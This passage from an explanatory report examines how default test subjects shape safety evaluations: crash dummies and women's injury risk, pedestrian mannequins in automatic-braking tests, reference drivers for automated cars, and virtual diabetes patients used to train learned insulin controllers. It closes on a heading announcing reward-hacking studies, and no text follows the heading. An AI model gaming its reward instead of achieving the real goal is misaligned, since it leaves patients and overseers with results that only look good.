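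The study covers many cases, but missing data weaken it. About 68% of the people lacked at least one relevant piece of information, and nearly half the cases lacked the car's change of speed, so Craig and colleagues estimated the missing values statistically. An earlier, 2023 version of the study found a fairly even split between the sexes, but it had wrongly left out people with no injury to the body part in question. Correcting that error moved the results towards higher odds of injury for women.

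Because the models adjust for height, they estimate the effect of being female at a given height. The sex comparison may therefore miss any danger that women face because they are shorter and so sit closer to the wheel. However, height itself had no significant association with 86% of the injuries.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found that vehicles and crash circumstances explain part of women's greater injury risk. Its *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* reports that over 20% of the men in the data crashed in pickups, compared with under 5% of the women, and that men were more often driving the car that struck the other. After adjusting for such differences, *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males* still put women's odds of moderate injury in frontal crashes at 2.23 times men's,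 but the ratio was 0.98 for serious injuries outside the arms and legs. A later study, *Comparison of male and female SUV-driver injury rates in similar crashes*, found 17% more serious or fatal injuries among women. When the other vehicle was also an SUV, the difference was 11% and not significant.

These studies agree most closely on moderate injuries, especially to the legs and feet. The evidence that a large difference in deaths between women and men remains in new cars is much weaker.

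### What closed the fatality gap

The fatality gap shrank before any regulator adopted the THOR-05F, so closing most of it did not require an anatomically female dummy. But from 2003 onwards the tests also used the scaled-down female dummy, and carmakers were adding better air bags, belts that tighten at the start of a crash, and devices that let the belt give a little before it crushes the chest. Among belted people, Noh and colleagues put women's extra risk of death at 21% in cars without air bags and 5.8% in cars with all of this equipment.

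In *Newer Cars Appear to Significantly Reduce Gender Disparities in Crash Outcomes*, NHTSA credited stronger safety standards for the smaller gender gap in crash outcomes. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the small female dummy, because the new dummies, tests and equipment arrived together. Even a crude female dummy may have been much better than none, or the new equipment may have helped women more regardless of which dummy its designers used.

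It is less clear that the injury gap between women and men has narrowed. Craig and colleagues used 36 statistical models to compare cars from before and after the 2009 model year. The gap shrank in 21 of them, but only one reduction was statistically significant. The case for the THOR-05F therefore rests mainly on injuries that people survive. The dummy measures the lower legs in more detail, which should help protect them if regulators include those measurements in the score. Because it is designed for frontal crashes, it will not directly help in rollovers, where women had significantly higher odds of 14 of the 25 injuries.

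### Neither dummy is an average woman

A 5th-percentile woman is as unrepresentative of women as a very short man is of men. Good results for a small female dummy and a mid-size male dummy don't guarantee a good result for an average woman, because she differs from the first in size and from the second in both size and shape. The usual defence of testing towards the ends of a range is that a restraint that protects both a small woman and a mid-size man should also protect people in between, which works if risk changes smoothly with size.

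Rear-impact tests provide some direct evidence on this. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Svensson (2026) tested dummies of an average-size woman and man at 16 kilometres an hour in seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. Both seats had protected women and men differently in real crashes. The two dummies moved in noticeably different ways, and Svensson concluded that results for one sex could not adequately predict the other's response. Two seats are a small sample, and whiplash in a slow rear impact is a different problem from a broken leg in a frontal crash. Still, the study compares an average woman's body with an average man's, which US tests never do.

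Vogel (2026), in the *Iowa Law Review Online*, argues for using the THOR-05F in the star ratings and continuing research on a dummy that represents an average-size woman. NHTSA is collecting data to help it decide whether it needs such a dummy.

Age and build matter as well as sex. In a 2013 study, NHTSA estimated that fatality risk rose by about 3.1% for each year of age, so being five or six years older added roughly as much risk as being female did in the cars of that period. In the newer study, obesity was often associated with higher odds of injury. Building dummies for every combination of sex, age and build would be very expensive, which is one reason researchers also use simulated bodies.

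### Virtual human bodies

A *human body model* is a computer model of bones, organs and soft tissue used in simulated crashes. It resembles the mesh phantoms of radiation protection, but it must also move, bend and break. Programmers divide the body into many small pieces, called finite elements, and give each one the stiffness and strength of the tissue it represents. At each small time step, the program calculates the forces on every piece, moves it accordingly and updates the strains. A dummy's sensor might record that the chest has compressed by 35 millimetres, while a human body model can show which rib would break.

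NHTSA supports an international consortium that develops computer models of the human body, including one of an average-size woman. Its researchers have used CT scans to vary the shape of the models' rib cage and pelvis. To study ankle injuries, they have changed the crash speed, the distance from knee to dashboard and the stiffness of the brake pedal. They have also used models of an average man and an average woman to look for seat belts and air bags that would reduce brain and chest injuries in both.

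Changing a virtual woman's weight or rib shape is far cheaper than building another dummy. But engineers still have to check the model's predicted movements and injuries against tests on real women's bodies, and there are few such tests. NHTSA needs more frontal tests on average-size women to validate its model, and is collecting data on women over 70 and women with obesity. Without those data, a model may have inaccurate bone strength even if its shape is accurate.

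### Scoring the collisions of self-driving cars

Developers of automated cars simulate far more collisions than anyone could stage, and they need a quick way to estimate the harm in each. Running a full virtual body every time would take too long, so they use injury-risk curves based on a few features of the crash. The most common is the car's change of speed, written Δv. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) gives this formula for the risk of fatal injury in a frontal crash:

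P = (Δv / 71)⁴,

with Δv in miles an hour and P limited to 1. A change of 30 miles an hour gives a risk of about 3%, and 40 gives about 10%. The formula has no term for sex, age or size, so everyone in the car has the same default body. If developers use it as the penalty for a collision during training, that default becomes part of the system's objective.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, has used injury estimates to test its cars. For *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), its researchers simulated what would have happened if human safety drivers had not taken over, and sorted real and simulated collisions by likelihood of injury. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) sets out a pass criterion that compares the system with a model of a human driver, both on collisions of any severity and on those with a risk of serious injury, defined as at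 least level 3 on the standard six-point scale.

These totals describe collisions but do not show how the harm divides between women and men, or between younger and older passengers. A risk curve could include sex and age, but the developer would still have to choose who sits in the simulated car. Averaging over likely passengers would be better than assuming a young man, although the average could hide a high risk for one group, as effective dose does.

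Using a single default body distorts a comparison between two drivers less than it distorts an estimate of how many people will get hurt. If women's risk is higher by the same factor in every crash, that factor largely cancels when Waymo compares its car with the human model. The choice of body matters more when the system changes the kind of crash. Suppose a curve gives a man a 10% risk of moderate injury in both a frontal crash and an impact on his own side of the car. With the odds ratios from Craig and colleagues, a woman's risk would be about 14% in the frontal crash and 10.4% in the side impact. A program that used the man's curve would rate the two crashes as equally bad, although the side-impact estimate is too uncertain to show that they differ this much for women.

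The choice of injury level also matters, because women's disadvantage is clearest for moderate injuries, level 2 on the scale, and Waymo's count of serious collisions starts at level 3. A crash likely to cause nothing worse than a broken ankle would usually appear only in the count of all collisions, alongside minor ones that hurt nobody.

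## Pedestrians and reference drivers in tests of automated driving

Tests of automated driving also depend on two default subjects outside the car: the pedestrian it must avoid and the human driver whose performance it must match.

### The standard pedestrian

From September 2029, nearly all new cars and light trucks in the United States will have to brake automatically for pedestrians. The rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, makes no exception for automated cars. Testers check a car by driving it at a mannequin on a moving platform. The mannequin has no injury sensors, because it only has to look like a person to cameras and radar.

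NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) defines two mannequins, an adult based on a 50th-percentile man and a child of six or seven, but none based on an adult woman. Both have black hair, a black top, blue legs, black feet and a blank face. Their legs swing as they move, but their arms stay still. The mannequins' dimensions come from an international standard that, according to ISO (2018), covers targets representing an adult or a child. AB Dynamics' *DRI Soft Pedestrian 360 Product Specification* (2026) lists one commercial pair, 180 and 115 centimetres tall.

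The current text of the rule, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, sets out these tests:

| What the mannequin does | Mannequin | Its speed (km/h) | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the right | Adult | 5 | 10–60 | Day and dark |
| Crosses from the left | Adult | 8 | 10–60 | Day |
| Crosses from behind parked cars | Child | 5 | 10–50 | Day |
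| Stands in the road, facing away | Adult | 0 | 10–55 | Day and dark |
| Walks ahead of the car | Adult | 5 | 10–65 | Day and dark |

"Dark" means at most 0.2 lux, roughly moonlight, and testers test the low and high beams separately. A car fails if it touches the mannequin, and it gets no second attempt. Testers use the child mannequin only in daylight.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of cars in Europe, uses mannequins built to the same international standard. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) has adult mannequins walking at 5 kilometres an hour and running at 8, and it uses the child mannequin both by day and at night. It also includes pedestrians crossing a side road as the car turns into it. In most of the pedestrian tests, a car that slows down but still hits the mannequin can earn part of the score.

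Euro NCAP now varies these tests in what it calls *robustness layers*. A tester may change the mannequin's speed, start it closer to the car's path or turn it at an angle. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) adds parked bicycles, rubbish bins, bollards and the headlights of an oncoming car. These changes are a physical version of domain randomisation.

### Slow walkers and the hardest case

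AARP, which represents older Americans, asked NHTSA whether testing with a walking speed of 5 kilometres an hour was enough to protect people who walk more slowly. NHTSA acknowledged that its two test speeds represent able-bodied adults walking and running, but declined to add a slower one, arguing that a car has more time to recognise a slow pedestrian and stop.

A slow walker is among the easiest cases for a car that must react in time, though the hardest for a crossing signal that must stay green long enough. The adult who crosses from the right starts 4 metres from the centre of the car's path and reaches it in about 2.9 seconds at 5 kilometres an hour. At half that speed, the car would have 5.8 seconds. NHTSA also tests a person standing still, so its speeds cover both ends of the range. Euro NCAP's variations include an adult walking at 3 kilometres an hour, which directly checks the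 effect of a slower pace.

The able-bodied default probably does little harm as far as speed is concerned, because a car that can stop for a runner can also stop for a walker. This reasoning does not cover appearance. Someone who walks slowly may be using a frame or leaning on another person, and a camera may not recognise that shape even with plenty of time.

### The pedestrian in reflective clothing

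A car that stops at night for a mannequin in a black top may not stop for someone in a reflective jacket, even though black is harder to see. Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three cars for IIHS in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, and two of them had this problem.

Kidd and Spivey tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, a 2023 Mazda CX-5 and a 2023 Subaru Forester. Each car approached a crosswalk in the dark at 40 kilometres an hour while an adult mannequin crossed from the near or the far side. The mannequin wore black clothes, black clothes under a reflective running jacket, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. Street lighting was off, at 10 lux or at 20 lux, the level the US highway authority recommends for crosswalks. Two extra conditions for high beams brought the total to 26 combinations, and they ran each up to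 three times per car, for 167 runs in total.

The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the runs, but the average hides very different results:

- The Honda hit it in 84% of 55 runs. It never slowed for the jacket or the strips, even under the brightest street lights, although with street lighting it did slow for black and white clothes.
- The Mazda hit it in 88% of 59 runs. It never slowed for the strips. In black clothes under 20 lux the mannequin got an 84% cut in speed, but adding the jacket reduced that to 62%. Without street lights the jacket helped, raising the cut from 30% to 53%.
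- The Subaru hit it in 2% of 53 runs, which is a single collision. The mannequin was wearing the strips.

Strips on the joints help human drivers because they highlight how a person moves. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the Honda and Mazda systems may have registered separate bright pieces rather than a whole body. They did not test this explanation and do not know why the systems failed.

Tests with the standard mannequin could not have revealed any of this, because its clothes never change. A tester can repeat the run at different speeds and in different light, but the results still apply only to someone in a plain dark outfit. A manufacturer could also tune its software to that outfit without noticing. Kidd and Spivey warn that the requirements for mannequins may encourage such narrow designs, and ask testing organisations to vary the clothing.

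Three cars are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and the strips were on black cloth, whereas road workers wear them on bright fluorescent material. But a later test by AAA, the American motoring organisation, also found large differences between cars. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the effects of high-visibility clothing like that worn by roadside helpers ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The same tests found that cars avoided 60% of night-time impacts in 2025, compared with none in 2019. The systems have therefore improved greatly at night, but they are still unreliable for people in high-visibility clothing. They are still worth having, since IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) puts the overall reduction in pedestrian crashes at 27%.

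Neither test programme has yet put its mannequin in different clothes. The US rule fixes the colours by law. Euro NCAP has a robustness layer called "Appearance", which covers differences in colour, accessories and shape, but manufacturers claim it with data from ordinary driving and Euro NCAP runs no test to check them. Under its scoring formula, the layer is worth only about 0.11 of the 10 points available for pedestrians. Manufacturers therefore have little incentive to make their systems handle these differences, which do not affect results on the test track.

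### Pedestrians in the CARLA simulator

A simulator can easily change a pedestrian's clothes if it contains the clothes. CARLA, a free driving simulator that many researchers use to train and test automated cars, has a library of ready-made adults and children. Its *release 0.9.13* (2021) added four pedestrians, two of them children, and version 0.9.16 (CARLA, 2025) added a wheelchair that works with most of the existing pedestrian models.

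Wheelchair users were added to simulators late, and they were missing from real data too. *X World* (2021) reported that people with disabilities were entirely absent from large datasets in computer vision and robotics. Later, *DiverSim* described people with wheelchairs, walkers or canes as often underrepresented in the datasets used for driver-assistance systems. Simulation is especially useful here because a fleet of cars may drive for years before it records a wheelchair user crossing a junction at night.

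A simulator's library may include a pedestrian in a wheelchair, but one appears in a test only if someone selects that model. CARLA comes with an example script that fills a town with traffic, but unless the user changes two settings, none of its pedestrians run or cross the road outside a crossing. A developer who relies on the script's defaults can include children of every appearance and still never test how the system responds to one who runs out between parked cars.

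### Detection by age, sex and skin tone

Before a car can brake for a pedestrian, its software has to find the person in the camera image. Several researchers have checked whether the software finds some people less often than others. The usual measure is the *miss rate*, the share of people in a set of images whom the software fails to mark.

Li, Chen and colleagues released the largest of these tests in 2023 and later retitled it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They labelled the pedestrians in 8,311 street images by apparent age, sex and skin tone, then ran eight research detectors on the images. The miss rate for children was about 20 percentage points higher than for adults. In the first version, they reported a gap of about 7.5 points between darker- and lighter-skinned pedestrians and about 1 point between women and men. In the later version, they emphasised age and also found significant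 differences between the sexes at night.

*Age and Gender Bias in Pedestrian Detection Algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) had found much the same pattern with older software. All 24 detectors missed children more often than adults, but the average difference between men and women was not statistically significant.

The evidence for a difference in detection is strongest for age. A child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, which would make detection harder even with balanced training data. The result for skin tone is less secure, partly because Li and colleagues could label skin tone for only 3,513 people, compared with 20,115 for age. The overall difference between the sexes is small, so using a mannequin modelled on a man probably misses little about detection in daylight. Crash dummies are different, because a woman's body changes how a collision affects her.

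A gap in miss rates also does not necessarily mean an equal gap in collisions. These detectors, most of them from academic research, judge one picture at a time. A car's cameras capture the same pedestrian in dozens of successive frames, and the car may also have radar or lidar. If the software misses a child in one frame, it may detect the child in the next, soon enough for the car to stop. But extra frames do not help if the software misses the child for the same reason in every frame, as seems to have happened with the Honda and the reflective strips.

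### The competent and careful driver

A pedestrian can step out too close for any car to stop in time, so regulators need a way to separate the collisions a car should have prevented from the rest. They often compare the car with an imaginary human driver.

UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway, to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions that a "competent and careful" human driver could prevent. For situations such as another car cutting in, its guidance assumes that this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. Several of these values come from Japanese research on drivers.

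The American braking rule also contains a scripted driver. In some of its tests with a car ahead, a robot presses the brake 1 second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at an average of 0.4 g. This tests whether the car adds force when a person brakes too gently, and NHTSA does not use the robot as a benchmark. In the pedestrian tests, nobody presses the brake. The rule also measures the warning's loudness at the right ear of a 50th-percentile male driver. This default is unlikely to matter much, since a smaller driver's ear is only slightly away from that position.

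These numbers make it possible to see how the choice of driver sets the pass mark. If a driver travelling at speed v waits t seconds and then brakes at a constant rate a, the stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a).

At 60 kilometres an hour, or 16.7 metres a second, the scripted American driver covers 16.7 metres before braking and 35.4 while braking. The driver in Regulation 157 covers 19.2 metres before braking, 9.5 while the braking builds up and 13.6 under full braking. The third driver in the table is the same driver after looking away from the road for one second.

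| Driver | Delay before braking | Braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | 1.15 s | 0.774 g | 42.3 m |
| US braking script | 1.0 s | 0.4 g | 52.1 m |
| UN driver, distracted for a second | 2.15 s | 0.774 g | 59.0 m |

If a pedestrian steps into the road 45 metres ahead and stops there, an automated car that needs 48 metres to stop will hit them. The collision counts as preventable, and the car fails, if the car is compared with the first driver, who would have stopped with almost 3 metres to spare, but it counts as unavoidable, and the car passes, if the comparison is with either of the other drivers. Regulation 157 does not apply its reference driver to pedestrians in this way, but the logic of the comparison is the same.

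An unrealistically good reference driver makes the test stricter, unlike an overly cooperative simulated customer. If the reference were a realistic average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk, an automated system could crash more often and still pass.

### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Waymo's reference driver, the human model in its 2022 paper on collision avoidance testing, is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo's researchers based its reaction time on how real drivers respond in traffic conflicts, so it reacts quickly to a sudden, obvious danger and more slowly when the signs build up gradually. This is more realistic than a constant reaction time of 1.15 seconds, but harder for an outsider to check, because someone has to judge when the danger became apparent.

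In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) reconstructed fatal crashes from Arizona. They simulated the crashes with either NIEON or Waymo's system in place of the driver who had to respond to another road user's mistake. Across 16 simulations, NIEON avoided 10 collisions (62.5%) and Waymo's system avoided 12 (75%), a difference of only two crashes. NIEON reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 84%, and Waymo's system reduced it by 93%. The attentive human model did well enough to suggest that many of these deaths would not have happened if the responding driver had been alert and sober.

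NIEON is a demanding standard for how a car responds once a conflict has begun, but it is less informative about how the car got into the conflict. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation that included whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time.

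Both could be right. If the model driver enters the scene at the same speed as the car, the comparison measures only which of them brakes better from 17 miles an hour, but a careful person who saw children, a crossing guard and a row of parked cars might already have been driving at 10.

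## Virtual diabetes patients and learned insulin controllers

A program that controls an insulin pump calculates doses from glucose readings, so the simulated patient used to test it needs no face, clothes or reaction time. Developers use a *virtual patient*, a set of physiological parameters that makes a simulator respond like one particular patient.

### Type 1 diabetes and the artificial pancreas

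People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that helps tissues take up glucose from the blood and restrains the liver from releasing more. *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) gives the usual target range for blood glucose as 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Years of high glucose can lead to blindness, kidney failure, heart disease and the loss of limbs. Low glucose is more immediately dangerous because the brain runs mainly on glucose and stores only a few minutes' supply.

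An insulin pump delivers insulin under the skin, both as a slow background flow called the *basal* rate and as a larger dose, or *bolus*, at meals. A separate sensor estimates glucose every few minutes. An *artificial pancreas* links the two with a program that reads the sensor and adjusts the pump.

The program has to cope with delays, because insulin from a pump takes time to reach the blood and keeps working for hours. If the program answers every high reading with another dose, the doses add up and glucose can later drop dangerously low. People also differ greatly in how strongly they respond to insulin, so a dose that suits one person may harm another. Because dosing mistakes are dangerous, a program that learns by trial and error has to do so in a simulator.

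### From 204 healthy people to 300 virtual patients

Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the UVA/Padova simulator, which *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* describes as the most used of its kind. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator in place of animal trials for some insulin treatments, including artificial-pancreas programs.

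Automated pumps are now in everyday use, partly because of the simulator. Visentin reports that the FDA's decision dramatically sped up the approval of human trials. *Diabetes Technology* calls this kind of simulation a critical step toward the artificial pancreas because it can run a whole day of treatment in under two seconds. It also warns that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people. Developers use the simulator to test extreme situations and weed out poor programs, and a human trial can then reveal problems that did not appear in the virtual patients.

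The simulator keeps a running account of glucose. The liver and digested food add it to the blood, while the brain, the kidneys and other tissues remove it. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, give the equation the 2008 version used for the uptake that depends on insulin. In simplified notation it is

U = (V₀ + V₁ × X) × G / (K + G),

where U is the rate of uptake, G is the glucose in the tissues, X is the current effect of insulin, and V₀, V₁ and K are parameters. With a higher V₁, the same insulin removes more glucose. A virtual patient is a full list of such parameters, covering digestion, the liver, the kidneys and the absorption of insulin as well.

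To get realistic values for these lists, the developers fitted the model to unusually detailed measurements from 204 healthy people, including estimates of how fast glucose entered and left the blood. From this they estimated the average of each parameter and how the parameters vary together. They had no equally reliable figures for people with diabetes, so they adapted the healthy ones. For type 1 diabetes, they kept the variation between people the same and changed some of the averages, for instance by raising the liver's output of glucose. For children and adolescents, they changed the averages again, making children more sensitive to insulin than adults, and adolescents less sensitive than adults. Then they drew 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children at random.

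The virtual children are therefore adults with shifted averages, much as the small female crash dummy was a scaled-down man. If children with diabetes differ from one another in ways that healthy adults do not, the simulator will not reproduce those differences.

The healthy starting point seems to have done little harm, at least for adults. Visentin notes that nobody had checked the simulator against clinical data when the project began. The first check used 96 records of glucose after a meal, taken from 24 people with type 1 diabetes who each ate dinner and breakfast on two occasions. Visentin gave 100 virtual adults the same meals and insulin and found that those in the 2013 version were representative of real patients of similar age.

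Visentin then fitted the model to 47 more patients, each studied for 23 hours on three occasions, and obtained parameters distributed much like the simulator's own. This second result is weaker support than it looks, because the fitting method used the simulator's distribution as its starting assumption, which pulls the estimates towards that distribution. The method needed this assumption because the patients' records contained too little information to determine every parameter.

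### Low glucose, mornings and exercise

*A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* notes that the 2008 version underestimated low glucose. This is a serious fault in a safety test because an insulin overdose does its quickest harm by causing low glucose.

Dalla Man and colleagues made two main changes in the 2013 version. Experiments had shown that insulin works more strongly once glucose falls below a certain level, so they multiplied insulin's effect by a factor that grows as glucose drops. They also added glucagon, a hormone that prompts the liver to release glucose. The glucagon response fades the longer someone has had diabetes, but the 2008 virtual patients had ages and no dates of diagnosis, so they used published data on when people develop the disease to assign each patient a plausible number of years with diabetes.

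They also lowered the patients' average resting glucose from 140 to 120 mg/dL, to match the target in recent trials, and screened out implausible patients. One screening rule removed any patient whose combination of parameters lay beyond the 95th percentile of distance from the average. This rule excludes patients who could not exist, but it may also exclude some who are possible but rare, and these are the most informative patients for a safety test.

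Neither version was valid for more than a single meal. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that a virtual patient who ate the same meal at breakfast, lunch and dinner would produce the same glucose curve each time. In real people, the response to insulin changes during the day, and glucose often rises towards morning.

Visentin studied this variation with data from 20 patients whose meals contained chemical tracers. On average, they were less sensitive to insulin at breakfast than later in the day, although the difference was not statistically significant in this small group. Individuals varied so much that Visentin defined seven daily patterns and assigned one to each virtual patient. The 2017 version included daily variation and a rise in glucose at night. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator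 Goes From Single Meal...*, describe these additions as extending the simulator's valid range from one meal to one day.

An unchanging simulated patient can hide a controller's strengths as well as its faults. Visentin found that, over a simulated month, a controller that adapts to its patient did better than one that does not. The adaptive controller would have had much less to adapt to if the patients' bodies had never changed.

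*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out that the UVA/Padova simulator still does not model physical activity, which can lower glucose sharply. The study instead used a simulator with 99 virtual patients, based on 20 real people who had exercised under observation. The UVA/Padova patients are also grouped only by age, with no group for pregnancy, when insulin needs change a great deal.

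Patients' behaviour is harder to add to a simulator than their physiology. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that simulated trials in general do not reproduce real-world use, where people skip treatment, make dosing mistakes and take other medicines.

### The free copy

Many machine-learning researchers use simglucose, a free program written in Python, instead of the original. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* explains that the original is proprietary and requires researchers to build their algorithms inside Simulink, a commercial engineering package. *Dynamic Insulin Basal Needs Estimation and Parameters Adjustment in Type 1 Diabetes* lists the patients in simglucose as 10 children, 10 adolescents and 10 adults.

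The program implements the 2008 version, so its users get neither the 2013 fix for low glucose nor the 2017 daily cycle. Version 3.2 of the paid product also still assumed that insulin sensitivity stays the same all day, according to *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients*.

The FDA's acceptance applied to the universities' own simulator, for certain treatments, years before simglucose existed. Yet *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, which tests a learned controller on simglucose, cites the approval and describes its experimental conditions as "highly consistent with clinical practical applications". That description overstates the realism of the test, because the virtual patients never exercise and their physiology doesn't change with the time of day. The test also used only the 10 adults and 10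 children. It left out the adolescents, who respond least to insulin and whose glucose varied more than the adults' when Dalla Man and colleagues gave every virtual patient the same meal.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) wrote their own simulator for *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but its physiology too builds on UVA/Padova equations published in 2007 and 2009. It adds type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. It also adds a patient who may decline the program's advice, a step towards realistic behaviour.

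### One training patient and nine new ones

Kwon and colleagues asked what happens when a program learns on one virtual patient and then treats others. They tested eight algorithms for *safe reinforcement learning*, which adds a safety limit to the usual goal. The program maximises the usual expected total reward,

E[Σ γᵗ × Rₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗ × Cₜ] ≤ d,

where Cₜ is a cost for dangerous or excessive treatment at step t and d is the limit. The limit applies to the average outcome with the patients used in training. It guarantees nothing about anyone else.

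The program recommended boluses and meals, while the basal rate stayed fixed. Each algorithm produced nine policies, one for every combination of three age groups and three conditions (type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one). Kwon and colleagues trained each policy only on patient 1 in its group, in one-day runs, then tested it on patients 2 to 10 for a simulated week.

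Their main measure is *time in range*, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL:

| Algorithm | Training patient | Nine new patients | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
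| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

Ten percentage points of time in range equal 2.4 hours a day. Kwon and colleagues wanted time in range above 80% and an average score below 5 on an index of glucose risk. Seven of the algorithms met both goals with the training patient, but none met either goal with the new patients. PCPO was the only one that did not get worse, but it performed badly with every patient, so a small gap between the training patient and new patients does not show that a controller is good.

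The comparison is between two sets of simulated patients, so it does not measure how a controller would do with real people. The loss could be larger if real patients differ from one another more than these virtual ones do, or smaller if they differ less.

Kwon and colleagues also deliberately trained on one patient, to imitate a shortage of patient data and to stop the program from memorising many different bodies. A developer using simglucose has 30 patients to train on, and could vary their parameters through domain randomisation. The experiment shows the danger of relying on a single default patient, but it provides little evidence about a controller trained on a wide range of patients.

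Part of the loss may come from patient 1 being easy to treat rather than from the mismatch. In that case, any controller would do better with patient 1 than with the others, even one trained on all ten. Training a second set of policies on a different patient would help separate the two explanations. The average also doesn't show whether the score fell ten points for each of the nine new patients or ninety points for one of them.

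### A shield that predicts glucose

Kwon and colleagues leave the trained policy unchanged and check its recommendations during use with what they call a *shield*. The shield takes the bolus sizes that the policy rates most highly, pairs each with every available meal size, and predicts the patient's glucose after each combination. If the lowest predicted value is below 80 mg/dL, or the highest is above an upper threshold set somewhat below 180, the shield makes the policy much less likely to choose that combination.

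The lower threshold includes a margin for error. If the prediction is at most 10 mg/dL too high in 95% of cases, a dose with a predicted minimum of 80 mg/dL will keep the patient at or above 70 mg/dL at least 95% of the time. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the prediction, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the prediction less accurate.

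The shield's predictor adapts to each patient. It learns a small set of typical glucose responses, G₁ to G_K, and for a new patient it finds the weights w₁ to w_K that make the sum Σ wₖ × Gₖ fit recent readings most closely. A patient who reacts strongly to insulin gets different weights from one who reacts weakly, so the shield in effect uses an estimate of the actual patient instead of the default one.

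When glucose is below 60 mg/dL, fixed rules make the shield block all insulin and recommend carbohydrate, for example 15 grams. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL the shield does nothing, because small prediction errors in that range made it recommend carbohydrate repeatedly. This leaves the policy unchecked just as glucose begins to fall too low.

The shield helped most people with most algorithms, but the gains varied widely. The largest were in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where time in range rose by 14.2 points for PPO-Lag and 13.5 for CPO. In type 1 diabetes, the gains were 8.1 and 4.7 points. Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.1 points in type 1, but the results they list for the eight algorithms average 4.5. Averaging only the six algorithms that improved gives about 6.1.

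For type 2 patients without a pump, time in range rose for every algorithm, but for three of the algorithms glucose also swung more widely, which carries its own risks. A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose so aggressively that glucose then fell too low, and the meals it recommended in response raised glucose again. It could do better than the predictive shield when the underlying policy was very poor, as with PCPO.

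The predictor was trained on data from the same simulator used to test it, which gave it an advantage. Real glucose does not follow the simulator's equations, so the predictor would probably be less accurate for a real person.

### The risk formula and pregnancy

The definition of a good result can assume a standard patient too. Kwon and colleagues score risk with a formula that dates from 1997:

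risk(G) = 10 × f(G)², where f(G) = 1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)

and G is glucose in mg/dL. The formula gives these values:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Risk |
|---|---|
| 63 | 11.6 |
| 70 | 7.8 |
| 112.5 | 0 |
| 140 | 1.7 |
| 160 | 4.3 |
| 180 | 7.7 |

Risk is zero at 112.5 and nearly equal at 70 and 180, the two ends of the standard target range, although 180 is much further from 112.5. The formula therefore penalizes a fall more than an equal rise, which is reasonable because low glucose is the more immediate danger.

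The international consensus recommends a glucose range of 70 to 180 mg/dL for most people with diabetes, but 63 to 140 for pregnant women with type 1 diabetes, since high glucose can harm the fetus. The formula gives 11.6 at 63 mg/dL and 1.7 at 140, so it penalises the bottom of the pregnancy range about seven times as heavily as the top.

Suppose a controller kept a pregnant woman's glucose at a steady 160. It would meet both of Kwon and colleagues' goals, because her risk score would be 4.3 and her time in range would be 100% by the usual definition, even though it would be zero by the pregnancy definition. Adding pregnant women to the simulator would not stop the controller from passing, because the goals would stay the same.

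This failure is hypothetical. The formula's best value, 112.5, also lies inside the pregnancy range, so a controller that holds glucose very close to it would suit almost everyone. The choice of range matters when control is imperfect and the program has to accept more of one kind of error to reduce another.

### Cost and health in two reward-hacking studies

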